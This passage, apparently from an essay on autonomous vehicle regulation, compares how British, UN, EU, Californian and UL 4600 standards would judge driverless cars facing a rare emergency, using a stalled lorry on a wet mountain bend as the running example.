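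Defenders can answer that preventing an injury at a city junction matters as much as preventing one on a mountain road. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided about 841 injury crashes, so they would need to have about that many extra injury crashes in rare emergencies to cancel the benefit. Waymo also cites modelling by RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

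This is a strong argument for allowing the cars in cities, but a much weaker one for sending them over the mountain, because a company can keep the benefit in Phoenix without driving on wet mountain bends. The argument for mountain driving would be stronger if the benefit in cities depended on it, for example if passengers would give up driving themselves only for a service that went everywhere.

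### A careful and competent driver

British law holds driverless cars to a higher standard than the average driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

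The official copy marks the section as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

The draft uses "equivalent to" rather than "higher than", partly because nobody had defined a higher standard. Its ten principles describe behaviour in general terms. The car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because it would be some time before small trials in Britain produced enough data to test it. It expects the whole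 fleet to be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each car behaves like one. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, where examiners can watch how the car behaves many times, but a test drive is very unlikely to include a rare emergency such as a lorry past a blind bend.

The United Nations uses nearly the same comparison. Its new regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation introduces this requirement with the words "as a general concept", which leave a lot open. Draft guidance, summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept and doesn't presume that any one approach is better.

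The regulation still had one step left after 24 June 2026, the date many headlines gave for its adoption. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects this in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are outside that arrangement and voted on a parallel text, which countries must write into their own law.

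### Whether anyone knows how a competent driver would do

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. To match Waymo's rate, careful drivers would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as average. No one can check directly whether they do, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

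In simulation, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. In another study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are better evidence about competent driving than a comparison with average drivers, but they come from past crashes in one city.

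Rare emergencies are harder to measure. Police records include drivers who hit a stalled lorry but not those who stopped in time or got past, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Recordings of everyday driving include drivers who avoided a crash, but they contain few serious events. A European Commission presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used one of the best-known collections, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Only a handful of these are likely to involve a stationary vehicle past a blind bend.

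Experiments could fill part of the gap. The US government's planned trial of warning triangles has 256 drivers. Even if all of them stopped in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. But whether it is better to pass the lorry or wait behind it could change if as few as one in 900 following drivers (0.11%) failed to stop. A trial would need about 2,700 drivers with no failures to rule out a rate above that, and drivers in an experiment may be more alert than usual.

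A model can replace some of the missing data. An earlier regulation from UNECE, the UN body behind the new one, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. On the wet mountain road, with 60 m in view and braking at 3 m/s², that driver could stop in time from up to 57 km/h. A regulator could therefore say that a driverless car with the same reactions should enter the bend no faster than that.

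The model doesn't cover when to cross the solid line. Regulators would have to ask experienced drivers or examiners, who might disagree about whether to wait two minutes or twenty. The Dutch vehicle authority proposes to define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This is clearer than the British wording, and a panel of such drivers could at least identify choices that none of them would make. "Competent driver" is a usable standard for speed, distance and obvious mistakes, but for the choice between two risky manoeuvres on the mountain, the answer would mostly depend on who is on the panel.

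### What is reasonably foreseeable

Developers can avoid the problem of measuring human drivers by asking which dangers they themselves should have expected. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the new UN rules require a system to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries within its operational design domain. The European Union has used a similar approach since 2022. Its Regulation 2022/1426, published by EUR-Lex, requires fully automated vehicles to handle reasonably foreseeable critical situations. Manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users.

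Whether the lorry is foreseeable depends on how someone describes it. Obviously, vehicles will sometimes break down just past a bend, and US regulations specified years ago where lorry drivers should put a warning when it happened. But nobody would predict that a blue lorry will stall on one particular bend at dusk, in rain, while its driver waves a torch. Both descriptions fit the same event. A company defending itself after a crash has reason to choose the detailed one, and a lawyer for the injured has reason to choose one as broad as "an obstacle in the road".

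A fair description includes the details that change what the car should do and leaves out the rest. It can omit the lorry's colour, but it should include the lorry's position past a bend, because the car has to slow down before it can see the lorry, and the driver's wave, because it may make passing much safer. A developer who allows a car on mountain roads should therefore have expected stationary vehicles past bends, oncoming traffic, following traffic and people giving signals. By this test, the lorry is foreseeable even if nobody pictured it. So is a motorway closure that diverts traffic over the mountain, since police close motorways regularly.

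The test works less well for weaknesses in the car itself. Koopman's team found that a perception system had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers could have expected the system to miss some kinds of people, but they had no obvious reason to suspect yellow clothing before someone tested it. It is reasonable to demand that developers search for such weaknesses, as ISO 21448 requires, and leave a margin for the ones they miss, but not that they name every one in advance.

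A company with a larger fleet should also expect rare emergencies more often. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-billion-miles event about once every 83,000 years and can sensibly ignore it. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would meet one about every five years. A company with ten times as many cars would meet about two a year and could not reasonably call them unforeseeable.

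The word "preventable" also matters, because a car hit by a boulder falling from the rock face has failed no reasonable requirement. A collision with the lorry at 80 km/h was preventable, because a car that entered the bend at 60 km/h and reacted quickly would have stopped.

### A safety case that an assessor accepts

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The best-known standard for writing one is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, with Koopman leading the drafting. To follow it, developers must cover a list of topics in their argument, get an independent assessment, and keep measuring whether their assumptions hold once the cars are in use. The standard is voluntary, sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road tests.

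The new UN regulation requires manufacturers seeking approval to make a similar argument, called a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm, called the safety case the "center of gravity" of the parallel global text when that text was still a draft. Authorities can examine the simulations and tests behind the case and ask for more. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

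This approach helps with unforeseen events because it makes developers write down their assumptions. Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that the car may wait behind an obstacle for ten minutes because 999 in 1,000 following drivers will stop in time. An assessor can ask for evidence of that figure. If the true figure is 990 and five vehicles arrive during the wait, the risk of a crash is about 5% instead of 0.5%. The developer can also count near misses behind stopped cars and discover the error before anyone is hurt.

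But an assessor can miss the same danger the developer missed, and a developer who chooses and pays the assessor may prefer one who asks few questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials told an October 2026 meeting that some of the UN regulation's requirements have no matching provisions for assessing them. At the same meeting, Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system made a decision. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the rules as "definitive validation" of the technology.

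### Fallback and reporting

The United States does not require federal approval before a driverless car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened comments on an update, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash. Comments close on 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

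States fill some of the gap. California's April 2026 rules implement a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777. The law lets police give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and lets emergency officials tell companies to keep their cars out of an area. The DMV can also restrict a company's permit, as it did with Waymo on freeways in November.

| Rules | Unforeseen situations | Fallback | Reporting |
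|---|---|---|---|
| British draft principles | Keep control "during unexpected events" | Have a strategy for when the car may exceed its limits | The government publishes a yearly report and can demand data |
| UN Regulation 185 | Show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable | Reach a "mitigated risk condition" | Manufacturers monitor and report; cars record data on safety events |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Show that no unreasonable safety risk remains | Carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre | Manufacturers report safety problems to the authorities |
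| California | Leave or avoid an area when officials say so | Be able to reach a minimal risk condition | Companies report collisions |
| US federal policy | Recall cars with a safety defect | Voluntary guidance only | Companies report crashes |
| UL 4600 | Revise the argument when an assumption fails | Argue that the fallback is safe | Developers track their own measures of safety |

None of these rules specifies whether the car should cross the line, and most of their fallback requirements end with the car stopped. On the mountain road, much of the danger begins once the car has stopped. Delegates working on the UN regulation have noticed this problem. A British paper for the October meeting listed open questions about what a mitigated risk condition is, how to assess its risk and what duties continue after the car reaches it. Another paper suggested that new requirements might cover what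 a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive, as could happen on a mountain with no phone signal.

### Three cars and one lorry

Suppose the stalled lorry leaves one lane open, and three companies deal with it differently. The first company's car waits behind the lorry for an hour. The second company's car crosses the line and meets an oncoming vehicle. The third company never allowed its cars on the road.

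| Standard | Waits for an hour | Crosses and meets an oncoming vehicle | Never allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injuries overall | No fault unless someone is hurt | No fault unless someone is hurt | No fault |
| Careful and competent driver | At fault | At fault if it went too fast for both vehicles to stop | No fault |
| Reasonably foreseeable dangers | At fault if the developer ignored following traffic | At fault if the developer ignored oncoming traffic | No fault, if the developer has planned for diversions |
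| Accepted safety case | At fault if the case did not justify so long a wait | At fault if the case did not justify crossing | No fault, if the case shows that the car will stay away |

The standards differ most clearly in the case of the waiting car. If thirty vehicles an hour come from behind and one driver in 1,000 fails to stop, an hour's wait would lead to about 300 crashes in 10,000 such cases, compared with 57 for passing under the earlier assumptions. A careful driver would almost certainly have acted sooner. Yet usually nobody would be hurt, and a company with a good overall record could report the wait as a safe stop.

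The crossing car is harder to judge, because an oncoming vehicle may arrive even when crossing was the better choice. Both vehicles could stop within the 60 m in view if the car crossed at 7 km/h, but not at 40 km/h. A careful driver might have tried the slow crossing, though even that may not meet the Highway Code's condition that the road be clear. A human driver could also get out and look, or ask the lorry's driver to, and an examiner might fault anyone who did neither. An empty car would have to ask someone nearby, and if its developer never gave it a way to do so, the fault lies in the specification rather than in the car's choice at the lorry.

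The third company passes every test most easily because its cars avoid the road. People who live there will still drive themselves, and some will hit stalled lorries that a well-specified car would have avoided. The company's fleet figures will never include those crashes. The British Act could take them into account, because its test is whether the roads as a whole are safer with the cars than without them.
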